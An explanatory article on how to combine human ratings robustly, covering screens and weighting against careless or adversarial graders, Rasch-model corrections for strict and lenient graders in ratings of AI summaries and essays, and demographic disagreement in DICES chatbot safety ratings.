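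Li and colleagues repeated the scrambled-grader test with SUREAL and again found a large advantage. They also kept the number of corrupted graders at ten and raised, from 0 to 1, the probability that each vote by those graders was scrambled. The errors of the plain average and the screened averages rose almost in a straight line. SUREAL's error rose much more slowly and then levelled off.

As a simplified example, suppose 10 of 30 graders each scramble a share p of their votes. A scrambled vote equals, on average, the mean quality of all images, so it pulls every score towards that mean. If the true qualities have a variance of 1.25 and honest errors a variance of 0.5, the corrupted graders' errors have a variance of 0.5 + 2.5p. Each corrupted grader then has 1/(1 + 5p) of an honest grader's weight.

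| Share of the ten graders' votes that is scrambled | Pull towards the middle, plain average | Pull towards the middle, weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 33.3% | 7.7% |

More scrambling makes the bad graders' votes worse but also reduces their weight, and the two effects nearly cancel.

The true quality of the videos in both Netflix studies was unknown. Viola and Janowski (2025), in *A Framework for Simulating Subjective Experiments*, simulated 24 graders and 160 videos with known quality, then scrambled up to ten graders' votes. With ten fully scrambled graders, the plain average had an RMSE of 0.521 points. After BT.500 screening, the error never exceeded 0.266. The P.910 correlation screen and SUREAL's weighting did better still, and with typical graders they lost accuracy only when all ten graders' votes were scrambled.

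The plain average still correlated at about 0.95 or higher with the true qualities, so it kept the broad order of the videos, but small differences were harder to detect. Viola and Janowski compared two video codecs (methods of compression) whose average quality differed by 0.074 points. Without scrambling, a standard statistical test detected the difference 78% of the time. With ten scrambled graders, the rate fell to 20% without screening, 36% with BT.500 and about 60% with the correlation screen. Scrambled ratings would likewise make it harder to detect a difference between two similar AI systems.

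The correlation screen identified every fully scrambled grader, even when they outnumbered the honest ones. Independently scrambled votes largely cancel out, unlike colluders' votes, so the mean still follows the honest graders' pattern and barely correlates with any scrambled grader's votes.

### A stable score can still be wrong

Both Netflix studies measured error by comparing a method's scores on corrupted data with its scores on clean data, so their results show how stable a method is but not how accurate it is.

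In *Robustness and accuracy of mean opinion scores*, Saupe and Bleile (2025) measured both stability and accuracy. They simulated 250 datasets, each with 30 honest graders and 20 images, using grader biases, inconsistencies and image scores from KonIQ-10k, a large collection of rated photographs. They then added five graders who voted at random. The table shows five of the seven methods they compared in this test. ZREC is another soft method, which estimates bias and inconsistency from z-scores.

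| Method | Error against the true scores (RMSE) | Change from the method's own clean result |
|---|---|---|
| ZREC | 0.123 | 0.050 |
| SUREAL | 0.124 | 0.042 |
| BT.500, extreme votes | 0.143 | 0.102 |
| ESQR | 0.149 | 0.046 |
| P.910, correlation | 0.287 | 0.018 |

The correlation screen ranked first of the seven on stability and last on accuracy. It removed many honest graders with or without the random voters, so adding those voters changed little.

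The same screen did very well in Viola and Janowski's simulation. The difference is probably due to the choice of images. An unbiased grader's correlation with the true scores depends on how much the images vary in quality relative to the grader's noise. If the standard deviation is 0.7 for the noise and 1.2 for the qualities, the correlation is 1.2/√(1.2² + 0.7²) = 0.86, and the grader passes. If the standard deviation of the qualities is only 0.6, the same grader's correlation is 0.65, and the screen rejects them.

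Viola and Janowski's videos ranged from heavily compressed to nearly perfect, while KonIQ-10k contains ordinary photographs. Saupe and Bleile note that the ITU recommended the 0.75 threshold for entertainment videos and that a lower one might work better on their data. An evaluator who applied the 0.75 threshold to answers from several similarly good chatbots could easily reject most honest graders.

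The results also depend on the kind of bad grader. In Altieri and colleagues' tests, ESQR was more stable than ZREC when random scores replaced some of the ratings, but less stable when random voters joined the panel. Saupe and Bleile therefore searched for the most damaging votes against each method.

### Five attackers whose votes come from a search

The researchers replaced the five random voters with five attackers who knew the true scores and could test votes on the method and see the result. A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution, chose the votes. It started with 150 random sets of attack votes, combined the most damaging ones, made small random changes, and repeated this for 300 generations. They ran a separate search for each method on each of the 250 datasets.

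Without an attack, the plain average had an RMSE of about 0.115. The table shows the results under attack. The likelihood screen repeatedly removes the grader whose votes are least probable given the others' votes.

| Method | RMSE under attack | Honest graders discarded | Attackers kept | Attackers' share of the final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.206 | 5.0% | 29.8% | 5.0% |
| Mean absolute z-score | 0.212 | 5.1% | 48.2% | 7.8% |
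| Likelihood | 0.217 | 8.5% | 49.8% | 8.3% |
| ESQR | 0.292 | – | – | 12.3% |
| ZREC | 0.350 | – | – | 27.1% |
| SUREAL | 0.351 | – | – | 24.6% |
| Plain average | 0.372 | 0% | 100% | 14.3% |
| BT.500, extreme votes | 0.373 | 2.2% | 100% | 14.6% |
| BT.500, correlation | 0.432 | 23.0% | 97.3% | 17.5% |
| P.910, correlation | 1.582 | 93.4% | 38.6% | 76.5% |

None of the three ITU screens that discard graders beat the plain average. The P.910 screen removed 93% of the honest graders, leaving about two honest graders and two attackers on average. The attackers' share of the final weight averaged 76.5%, so they must have outnumbered the remaining honest graders in most datasets.

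The best attack against the plain average is to rate good images 1 and bad images 5. The five attackers are a seventh of the panel, so they move each image's average a seventh of the way towards the wrong end of the scale. An image with a true score of 3.5 loses about 0.36 points.

BT.500's screen for extreme votes caught no attackers, partly because coordinated attackers can shift the mean and widen the standard deviation enough that their own votes don't count as extreme. Suppose 30 honest graders rate an image 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and five attackers give it a 1. The attackers lower the mean to 3.57 and raise the standard deviation to 1.30. Their votes then lie 1.97 standard deviations from the mean, just inside the limit of two. Attackers can also use the balance condition to avoid rejection, by casting most of their extreme votes on one side.

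The mean absolute z-score screen would catch attackers who voted like this on every image, since their average would be near 2, above the limit of 1. To pass, attackers must stay closer to the honest votes, which limits the damage they can do. About half of them passed, and the error was still nearly twice that of the clean average.

The entropy screen led narrowly, partly because Saupe and Bleile set it to remove exactly five graders, a number real projects don't know. The z-score and likelihood screens did almost as well with fixed thresholds, so the advantage of simple screens doesn't depend on knowing that number. But Saupe and Bleile chose the thresholds by judgement and limited trials, and the best values may differ on other data.

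SUREAL, by contrast, did poorly despite the advantage of being tested on honest votes that the researchers had generated from its own model. Its error was 0.124 with five random voters, hardly more than the plain average's error on clean data, but rose to 0.351 with five optimised attackers. Good results against careless graders are therefore weak evidence of protection against sabotage.

These are the worst errors the search found, but worse ones may exist. A method could look safer than it is because its weak points are hard to find. The study also tested only one proportion of attackers, five among 35 graders, so it can't show whether the simple screens would get worse only gradually with ten or fifteen attackers.

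### When one attacker gets all the weight

SUREAL gave the attackers 24.6% of the total weight, although they were only 14.3% of the panel. In a 2026 revision of the study, which used a continuous rating scale, the attackers' average share rose to 98%. In 245 of the 250 datasets, a single attacker had all the weight in a panel of 35 graders.

This can happen because each grader's weight is 1/v², where v is the grader's inconsistency. If the estimated scores exactly match one grader's votes, apart from a constant bias, that grader's v is zero and their weight is infinite. The next round of estimates copies that grader's votes again, so the estimates stop changing. A minimum value for v or a cap on weights might prevent this, but Saupe and Bleile have not tested either fix.

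SUREAL's RMSE was 0.372, about the same as the plain average's 0.367, even though the attacker had total control. An attacker with all the weight who rated good images 1 and bad images 5 would cause a far larger error. Attackers probably have to stay fairly close to the honest scores to gain that control.

A soft version of the z-score screen did best on the continuous scale, with an RMSE of 0.265. ZREC had an RMSE of 0.360 and gave each attacker roughly seven times the weight of an honest grader. The most damaging votes against ZREC were mostly a 1 for images below the middle of the scale and a 5 for the rest. This pattern also worked best against a soft correlation method. Such votes exaggerate the honest graders' opinions without reversing them, so they correlate well with the mean. Some honest people rate this way too, and could distort the scores without meaning to.

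All the methods so far judge graders by how well they agree with others, but a grader may disagree because they have different tastes. *Unifying Image Quality Assessment Datasets* (2026) checks whether graders agree with themselves. It showed some images more than once and excluded the two of 42 people whose ratings varied widely for more than two of the repeated images. It kept the remaining graders' outlying votes, on the grounds that these often reflect personal preference. Checking for consistency can catch people who click at random without penalising unusual tastes, but it would miss a saboteur who gives an image the same false rating each time it appears.

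## Ratings of AI summaries corrected for strict and lenient graders

The standard screens for image ratings mostly keep strict and lenient graders, so an evaluator who wants to correct for them has to estimate how much each one shifts the ratings. Educational testers have long done this with essay scores. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied a method from educational testing to human ratings of summaries from OpenAI's summarisation research, and the correction changed which systems ranked highest.

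### When strictness distorts a comparison

If every grader rates every system, differences in strictness hardly affect the gaps between systems' average scores. The gaps become inaccurate when strict graders supply a larger share of one system's ratings than another's. Suppose strict graders score everything one point lower and supply 60% of system A's ratings but only 20% of system B's. A's average drops by 0.6 points and B's by 0.2, so the gap is off by 0.4. This can easily happen if a developer evaluates A in spring with one team of graders and B in autumn with another.

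Random assignment makes the expected gap correct, but leaves some noise. If a share p of the pool is strict by d points and each item has n graders, severity adds a variance of

p(1 − p)d²/n

to the item's mean rating. For p = 0.3, d = 1 and n = 3 this is 0.21/3 = 0.07, a standard deviation of 0.26 points. Over 100 items with newly drawn graders each time, it shrinks to 0.026.

But few projects draw new graders for every item. If the same five people supply all of A's ratings, severity adds a variance of 0.21/5 = 0.042 to A's score, no matter how many items they rate. If five other people rate B, severity alone gives the gap between the systems a standard deviation of 0.29 points. The number of different people therefore matters more here than the number of ratings. Exam boards have the same problem. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2021) point out in *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency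 Estimation* that averaging relies on random assignment to balance strict and lenient graders, and that in practice assignment is not fully random.

### Subtracting each grader's average

The simplest correction, mean-centring, subtracts each grader's own average from their ratings. It works if all graders rate the same items, or large random samples of them. Otherwise, a grader who happens to receive better items can look lenient. Suppose one accurate grader rates responses worth 5 and 4, and another rates responses worth 3 and 2. Their averages are 4.5 and 2.5, so both graders' ratings become +0.5 and −0.5, and the response worth 3 ties with the one worth 5.

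A z-score also divides by the standard deviation of the grader's ratings, which corrects for people who use only a narrow part of the scale. But it magnifies small differences when a grader happens to see similar items. In a set of ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 5, the 5 has a z-score of 1.73. In a set of 1, 3, 5 and 5, each 5 has a z-score of only 0.90.

Careless graders can do particular damage when ratings are converted to z-scores. If a grader clicks 3 on 99 items and 4 on one, that single 4 gets a z-score of almost 10, far higher than an attentive grader's ratings normally reach. The same stray 4 would barely change a plain average of the raw ratings.

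For years, the organisers of the annual WMT evaluation of machine translation had graders rate translations from 0 to 100, then converted each grader's ratings to z-scores before averaging them. In 2024 the main WMT task adopted Error Span Annotation, in which graders mark minor and major errors before they give a score. This gives graders a more concrete basis for their scores, although a strict grader can still mark more errors than a lenient one.

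### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates the quality of the items and the severity of the graders together. It can therefore allow for a grader who happened to get poor items. For each step up the rating scale, the model gives the odds that a grader chooses category k rather than the one below it:

log(P(k)/P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

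| Term | Meaning | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Quality of the item, such as one summary | Higher ratings |
| δ | Difficulty of the criterion, such as accuracy or coherence | Lower ratings on that criterion |
| ρ | Severity of the grader | Lower ratings from that grader |
| τₖ | Threshold between categories k − 1 and k | Fewer ratings of k or above |

All four terms are measured in logits, the units of log-odds. One extra logit of quality multiplies the odds of each upward step by about 2.7, and one extra logit of severity divides them by the same amount.

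For example, a grader with a severity of 0 rates a summary with a quality of 1 on a scale of 1 (poor), 2 (fair) and 3 (good). The thresholds are −1 and +1, and the criterion's difficulty is 0. The odds of a 2 rather than a 1 are e² ≈ 7.4, and the odds of a 3 rather than a 2 are e⁰ = 1. The probabilities of the three ratings are 6%, 47% and 47%, which gives an average of 2.40.

| Summary | Average from a grader with severity 0 | Average from a grader with severity 1 | Difference |
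|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 1 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Quality 3 | 2.88 | 2.71 | 0.17 |

The same severity lowers the better summary's score less, because both graders will usually give it a 3. Subtracting a constant number of points would overcorrect the scores of excellent summaries, and the Rasch model avoids this.

The estimates depend on several graders rating the same items. If two people rate the same 20 summaries and one is consistently harsher, the model attributes the difference to severity and adjusts for it on summaries that only the harsher person rated. An evaluator can then return to the original scale by calculating the rating expected from a grader of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, calls this the fair average. If the average severity is 0, the first summary in the table has a fair average of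 2.40, even if only the strict grader rated it.

When every grader rates every item on every criterion, the model ranks the items exactly as their plain averages do, because in the equation an item's ratings affect its estimated quality only through their total. The correction can therefore change a ranking only if different graders rated different items.

### Nineteen summarisers before and after the correction

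OpenAI had collected the ratings to test whether training on human feedback improves summaries. Fifteen trained graders scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 versions of language models and two baselines, which were human-written reference summaries and the first three sentences of each article. The dataset has 6,312 ratings for 639 articles.

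Many summaries had only one grader. On the 371 that had at least two, agreement was poor to moderate, with a weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50 depending on the criterion. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones. Most graders gave a great many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version of the Rasch model that gives each grader separate thresholds, so it can also describe graders who avoid the ends of the scale. They plot the graders' severities but don't give the numbers in the text. Most graders were close to average, but three of the 15 were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. One of the strict graders, number 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

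T5, with 11 billion parameters, had the highest mean rating of the models. A model trained on news summaries came second and one trained with human feedback came third, both with 6.7 billion parameters. After the ratings were corrected for strict and lenient graders, this human-feedback model and a smaller one with 1.3 billion parameters ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the graders who scored the larger human-feedback model were strict, and that one of them, grader 10, was reluctant to use the top of the scale. They conclude that raw scores misrepresent how the models compare.

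Only part of the change came from correcting severity. The larger human-feedback model moved from third place to second even under a comparison model with no grader terms. Replacing average ratings with logits can reorder systems because it stretches differences near the top of the scale.

A more serious problem is that the researchers fitted a separate model for each of the 19 systems, after trying a joint model whose parameters the data could not determine. Every Rasch model needs a fixed zero point, often set at the graders' average severity. If each fit does this, a system with mostly strict graders gets too low a quality estimate, because the model treats those graders as average. The paper describes no common anchor that would put the estimates on one scale. Without one, differences in severity between the groups of graders still affect the comparison of systems.

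The size of the distortion also depends on how much of each system's data came from strict graders, which is unclear because the paper has no table of these shares. According to the paper, most graders scored all 19 summaries of each article they evaluated, in which case severity would largely cancel out when systems are compared. But 6,312 ratings for 639 articles is about ten per article, so at most about half of the articles can have had all 19 summaries rated.

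The estimates also rest on few ratings. Each grader rated an average of about 22 summaries per system, and a seven-point scale requires estimating six thresholds for each grader. The study has no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so it shows that correction can change a ranking but not that the new ranking is more accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept.

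### Links between graders, and enough of them

A severity correction fails completely if the graders form separate groups with no rated items in common. Suppose one group rates only system A, another rates only system B, and A's average is one point higher. A may be better, or its graders may be more lenient. More data from the same design cannot show which, because both explanations fit the ratings equally well. To tell them apart, the groups need to rate some of the same items.

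Even with links, a correction can add more error than it removes. Let s be the standard deviation of the graders' severities and e that of the random error in a single rating. Leaving severity alone adds a variance of s² to a grader's ratings. Correcting it replaces this with the error of the severity estimate, which is roughly e²/m if the estimate rests on m linking ratings. The correction therefore helps only if

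m > (e/s)²

When e = 1, each grader needs at least 12 linking ratings if s = 0.3, but two are enough if s = 1. An evaluator can reduce the risk by shrinking uncertain severity estimates towards zero.

Clinical exams provide a good test of this trade-off. In *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, Yeates and McCray (2024) simulated exams in which separate groups of examiners assessed different students. To link the groups, examiners from every group also scored videos of the same few performances. The standard setting had 60 students, 48 examiners and 12 tasks, and 80% of the examiners scored four videos each. The researchers varied how much stricter one school's examiners were than the other's, and made the stricter school's students correspondingly better so that the difference in strictness didn't show in the raw averages. The scale ran from 6 to 27 points.

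| Difference in strictness, as a share of the scale | Average error of raw scores | Average error after correction | Students whose scores became more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 49% |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.59 | 75% |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.59 | 92% |

As examiners differ more in strictness, the error of the raw scores more than triples, while the error of the corrected scores hardly changes. But when the groups were equally strict, correction brought no benefit in the standard setting and raised the error by 22% when only half of the examiners scored two videos each. When all examiners scored eight videos, it lowered the error by 6%. Yeates and McCray recommend considering corrected scores only when groups differ by about 10–20% of the scale. On a 1–5 scale, 10% is 0.4 points, the size of the distortion in the example with systems A and B.

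### Lenient majorities and the zero point

The Rasch model measures each grader's severity relative to the other graders, as SUREAL does with bias. If 70% of graders are lenient by one point and the rest are accurate, setting the average severity to zero gives the lenient graders a severity of −0.3 and the accurate ones +0.7. The differences between graders are correct, so the items are ranked correctly, but every item's score is 0.7 points too high.

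Setting the median severity to zero instead protects the scores as long as lenient graders are a minority. The table assumes that the graders are well linked and that the model estimates their differences in severity exactly.

| Graders who are lenient by one point | Score error, average grader as zero | Score error, median grader as zero | Score error, zero from anchor items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
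| 40% | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +0.7 | +1.0 | 0 |

If the correction treats the average grader's leniency as zero, the error grows steadily with the share of lenient graders, as it does for uncorrected scores. If it uses the median grader instead, there is no error until lenient graders make up half the pool, and then the error jumps to the full point. Evaluators can detect that most graders are lenient only by using anchor items, whose quality is known from another source. If graders rate the anchors 0.7 points too high on average, the evaluator can lower all the scores by 0.7 points.

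*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested anchors with twelve language models as graders. The models scored 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human graders and the strictest 189 points below. All twelve correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer could not judge a grader's severity from its correlation.

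Sunkavalli then estimated each model's average shift from a few essays with human scores and subtracted it from the model's scores on other essays.

| Anchor essays | Typical error (RMSE), average of the models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Ten anchors gave about three quarters of the improvement that 100 gave. Most of the error remained because the models' scores differed from the human scores on individual essays, not only in their general level.

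Anchors matter most when a score has to reach a fixed threshold. With a pass mark of 600, one of the strictest models misclassified 57% of essays, nearly all of which should have passed. Correcting its scores with 100 anchors reduced the error rate to 26%, with more wrong passes than wrong fails.

An anchor has to be measured well, which takes many ratings or reliable experts. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared nine language models with people as graders of hate speech, using 70 social media comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. They fixed the comments' scores and the survey questions' difficulties at the values from human graders, then estimated the models' severities on that scale. They also built a second scale, without anchors, from the models' ratings of a larger set of comments. Its ranking of the comments correlated with the human ranking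 at 0.916, although the models had different standards for the most extreme kinds of hate speech.

### Simulations with more and more strict graders

In the simulation by Bonagiri and colleagues, the first strict graders hardly affected majority vote. Educational researchers have also varied the share of strict and lenient graders, but mostly to test whether statistics can detect them. In *Detecting rater bias using a person-fit statistic*, Aubin, St-Onge and Renaud (2018) simulated an exam with 12 examiners and 48 students. They made between one and six examiners (8–50%) strict or lenient by replacing 10–60% of the marks on their checklists with fails or passes. They repeated each of the 72 combinations 1,000 times. Their statistic measures how improbable an examiner's marks are, given the difficulty of each checklist point and each student's ability.

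On average, the statistic detected 84% of strict examiners but only 31% of lenient ones, with a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5%. Most marks were already passes, so changing some marks to passes often had no effect. OpenAI's summary ratings have the same problem, since a lenient grader is hard to recognise when most people already give 7s.

The share of biased examiners did not affect the detection rate, probably because Aubin and colleagues assumed that the difficulty of each checklist point was known from earlier exams, so biased examiners could not distort the standard. They warn that if the difficulties had to be estimated from the same ratings, detection would get harder as bias increases. Simulations by Wind and Jones (2019), in *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, are consistent with this warning. They compared several ways of linking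 graders, including anchor performances. Strict and lenient graders could be detected with all of them, but how well the indicators worked depended partly on the share of such graders.

Song and colleagues measured how biased graders affect the scores themselves, using simulations of between 500 and 3,000 test-takers with few or many biased graders. Biased graders substantially reduced accuracy, and a second rating of each answer recovered part of the loss. With two ratings, the hierarchical rater model performed best. It accounts for how strict or lenient each grader is and how inconsistently they grade, and it consistently outperformed a standard model with no grader terms.

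### Graders whose severity is not constant

All these corrections work less well if a grader's severity changes from item to item. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the usual models for assuming that a grader's severity is the same for every person assessed and doesn't depend on the order of grading. Those assumptions are wrong for a grader who gets stricter over an afternoon or dislikes one chatbot's style. In the OpenAI data, estimates of the same grader's severity varied noticeably between systems. Some of this variation may be noise from small samples, but if graders really are stricter with some systems, a single severity estimate per grader can't correct for it.

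Sunkavalli found a similar problem with language models, which rated weak Portuguese essays higher than humans did and strong ones lower. Random error in the human scores could produce the same pattern, because some of the essays with the lowest human scores were scored too low by chance. To test this, he took English essays with two independent human scores, sorted them by the first score and compared the models' scores with the second. The pattern disappeared in one of four sets of essays, reversed in another and persisted in two, where subtracting a constant from the models' scores can't remove it.

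A grader can also be strict on one criterion and average on another. The language models Sachdeva and Boudol studied needed much stronger evidence than people did to label a comment as dehumanising its target or calling for violence or genocide, but not to label it disrespectful or insulting.

Correcting for severity does not make all graders interchangeable, even when severity is roughly constant. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers, and separately to ratings by language models. After allowing for severity, individual human ratings still differed from the Rasch model's predictions by 0.89 points (RMSE) on a 1–5 scale. The rank correlation between the human quality estimates and those from the larger language models was 0.41. It rose to 0.69 without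 the crowdworkers, so their ratings must have differed from the experts' in more than general strictness.

Adversaries can evade a severity correction entirely. For example, an adversary might reverse a 1–5 scale, giving a 1 to responses worth 5 and a 5 to responses worth 1. If the responses are worth 3 on average, the adversary's ratings also average 3, so the estimated severity is zero. With three accurate graders and one such adversary, a response worth 5 averages 4 and a response worth 1 averages 2. The adversary has halved the gap between them, and the correction leaves it unchanged. An adversary who marks one system down and another up by the same amount also has an estimated severity of zero.

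An evaluator can look for such graders by checking for large residuals, the differences between a grader's ratings and the model's predictions. Models that also estimate each grader's consistency, such as the hierarchical rater model, can give these graders less weight. But like Dawid–Skene and SUREAL, these models then depend on honest graders to determine the overall pattern of ratings.

More elaborate models also need more data, which AI evaluations may not have. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined the wider family of models that includes the Rasch model, using 18,000 simulated conditions based on six AI benchmarks. Traditional estimation methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few AI systems or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Because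 the study used benchmark questions rather than human graders, its results do not directly measure the reliability of severity corrections. But the OpenAI summary data has similar features, with only 19 systems and ratings that cluster at the top of the scale.

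## Chatbot safety ratings where strictness may be a point of view

A severity correction assumes that a strict grader's scores deviate from a true score. But when rating a chatbot's safety, a strict grader may notice a harm that others overlook. Researchers can test this assumption with DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset in which dozens of people rated each conversation.

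### 350 conversations, each with 123 graders

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Graders judged the chatbot's last reply. In DICES-990, 173 graders in India and the US supplied 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. DICES-350 used 123 US graders, recruited for a balance of ages and races. Each rated all 350 conversations, so the strict graders can't have received worse conversations than the lenient graders.

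Graders for DICES-350 answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made a conversation's overall rating unsafe, so a few mistaken answers can make a grader look strict. Someone who ticks "yes" by mistake on 1% of questions would rate about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe. The team removed 19 graders for poor work. Just over 60% of the remaining 104 graders' ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

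### Groups differ, but individuals differ more

In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) reports that 36% of the 25 White graders and 70% of the 23 Black graders rated the reply unsafe. The history of racist violence in the US is an obvious explanation for the gap, but chance is another possibility. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration from a set of 350, and with groups this small, chance alone could produce such a gap on a handful of them.

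Across both sets, the statistical model showed no clear effect of race or gender alone. Combinations of traits mattered more, with South Asian women more likely than White graders to call a conversation unsafe and East Asian women less likely. Groups also reacted differently to severity. From conversations that experts considered benign to those they considered extreme, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% to 53% for Indigenous graders, but by only 11 percentage points for White graders. However, there were only ten Indigenous graders, and including combinations of traits hardly improved the model's predictions.

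*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compared agreement within each demographic group to agreement between that group and everyone else. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. White men's agreement was 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with others, a ratio of 1.26. Asian women had a ratio of 0.54, so they agreed more with outsiders than with one another. The team repeatedly shuffled the graders' demographic labels to test whether such ratios could arise by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, only the White men's ratio remained significant, and it was based on nine people. This group, which had the clearest shared standard, was also lenient. Its members chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the whole pool.

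Most of the disagreement is between individuals rather than demographic groups. *AltRA-Test* (2026) divides the DICES-350 graders into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, and finds agreement of 0.14 to 0.25 within the groups, compared with 0.20 in the whole pool. If these traits caused most of the disagreement, agreement within groups would be much higher than in the whole pool. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) likewise classifies most DICES conversations as unpolarized.

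### The argument for correcting strictness

The argument has three premises: there is one right standard, the majority is close to it, and deviation from that standard is error. A factual question, such as the boiling point of ethanol, has one right answer, and any other answer is a mistake. Even then the majority can be wrong, as it often was when Mechanical Turk workers judged mammograms.

Whether there is one right standard for rating offence or harm depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The people who wrote a safety policy can settle whether a reply breaks it. Whether a reply hurts the people it is about is mostly for those people to judge. If the evaluator wants to know how many users would object, the answer is the spread of ratings, so no single rating is correct.

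In-house safety experts labelled every conversation in DICES-350, and Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority vote contradicted them on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. If the experts are right, the strict minority was usually right too, and moving its ratings towards the majority adds error. But these experts also write the rating guidelines, so their labels are better evidence of what the policy forbids than of what hurts people.

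Strict ratings can also have several causes, only some of which are errors. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) inferred a rule for each DICES-350 grader from their ratings. A language model first marked the features of each conversation, such as a user asking for advice or a chatbot asking a follow-up question. An algorithm then looked for combinations of features that predicted when that grader would answer "unsafe". The paper compared each rule with one derived from the experts' labels.

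Some strict graders misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation, including the user's words, instead of only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting a harmful claim, or asked a friendly question that kept a harmful topic going. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy was unclear about them. Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation about a flat Earth, the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest, and Millennials were more likely than older graders to consider this reply unsafe. A severity correction would treat all these graders alike, but misunderstandings require better instructions, ambiguity requires a clearer policy, and differences in values require a decision about whose view should count.

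### When a fifth of the graders belong to the harmed group

Suppose ten people rate a reply from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). Two belong to a group that the reply demeans and give it a 1. The other eight give it a 4. For the rules that allow only two labels, a 4 counts as "safe" and a 1 as "unsafe".

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe |
| Median | 4 |
| Dawid–Skene | Safe, with odds of about 8.5 million to 1 |
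| Mean | 3.4 |
| Mean after severity correction, if 10% of replies demean the group | 3.46 |
| Mean after severity correction, if all replies demean the group | 4.0 |

Majority vote and the median would give the same results if the two had no objection at all.

The Dawid–Skene model also gives less weight to the group's future objections. In a set of 1,000 replies, for example, 200 might be unsafe for everyone, 100 harmful only to this group, and 700 harmless. All graders apply their own standard correctly 90% of the time. The model follows the majority and counts the 100 as safe. Group members call 90 of these and 70 of the harmless replies unsafe, so they seem to raise false alarms on 160 of 800 safe replies, or 20%, twice the rate of the other graders. An "unsafe" rating from them then multiplies the odds that a reply is unsafe by 4.5 instead of 9, even for replies that endanger everyone.

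Using the model's probabilities instead of its labels, as expected credit does, wouldn't help. The probabilities measure uncertainty about a single true label, and there is almost no such uncertainty here, even though 20% of the graders object.

The severity corrections in the table take the median grader as the zero point, which in the summary example protected scores from a lenient minority. If one reply in ten demeans the group and its members otherwise rate like everyone else, they seem strict by 0.3 points on average. The correction raises their 1s on the demeaning replies to only 1.3, but it also raises their 4s on ordinary replies, where they agreed with everyone else, to 4.3. If every reply in the evaluation demeans the group, its members seem strict by three points, and the correction turns each 1 into a 4. The Rasch model can erase the group's objection in the same way on its own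 scale.

Only the uncorrected mean always reflects the objection, because every rating affects it, which also makes it easy to sabotage. Two saboteurs could have produced exactly the same ten ratings, so a rule that uses only the ratings can't exclude sabotage and still count the group's objection.

### Asking the people a reply is about

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) builds on earlier criticism of majority vote and argues that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a text harms that group, since they bear the harm and have the most relevant experience. Its system predicts which group a text targets and then how graders from that group would rate the text on a five-point scale. Adding information about the graders' demographics and online experiences reduced the average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59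 points.

The researchers checked 100 texts by hand and found that the system had named exactly the right groups in only 58. A person's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem was about as useful as their race for predicting ratings across all graders. This again suggests that group membership is only a rough guide to someone's standard. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein warn against using predicted opinions instead of recruiting people from the groups concerned.

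A project that has recruited graders from each group can estimate a separate true label for each group. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 graders, 20% of them in a minority group, with five labels for each of 500 items. They varied how often the two groups disagreed and raised the average rate of random answers from 0% to 25%. As disagreement grew, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related models stayed accurate for the majority's labels but became less accurate for the minority's. A model that estimated separate true labels for each group recovered most of both sets, and random answers at the 25% rate lowered its accuracy for the minority by only about 4%.

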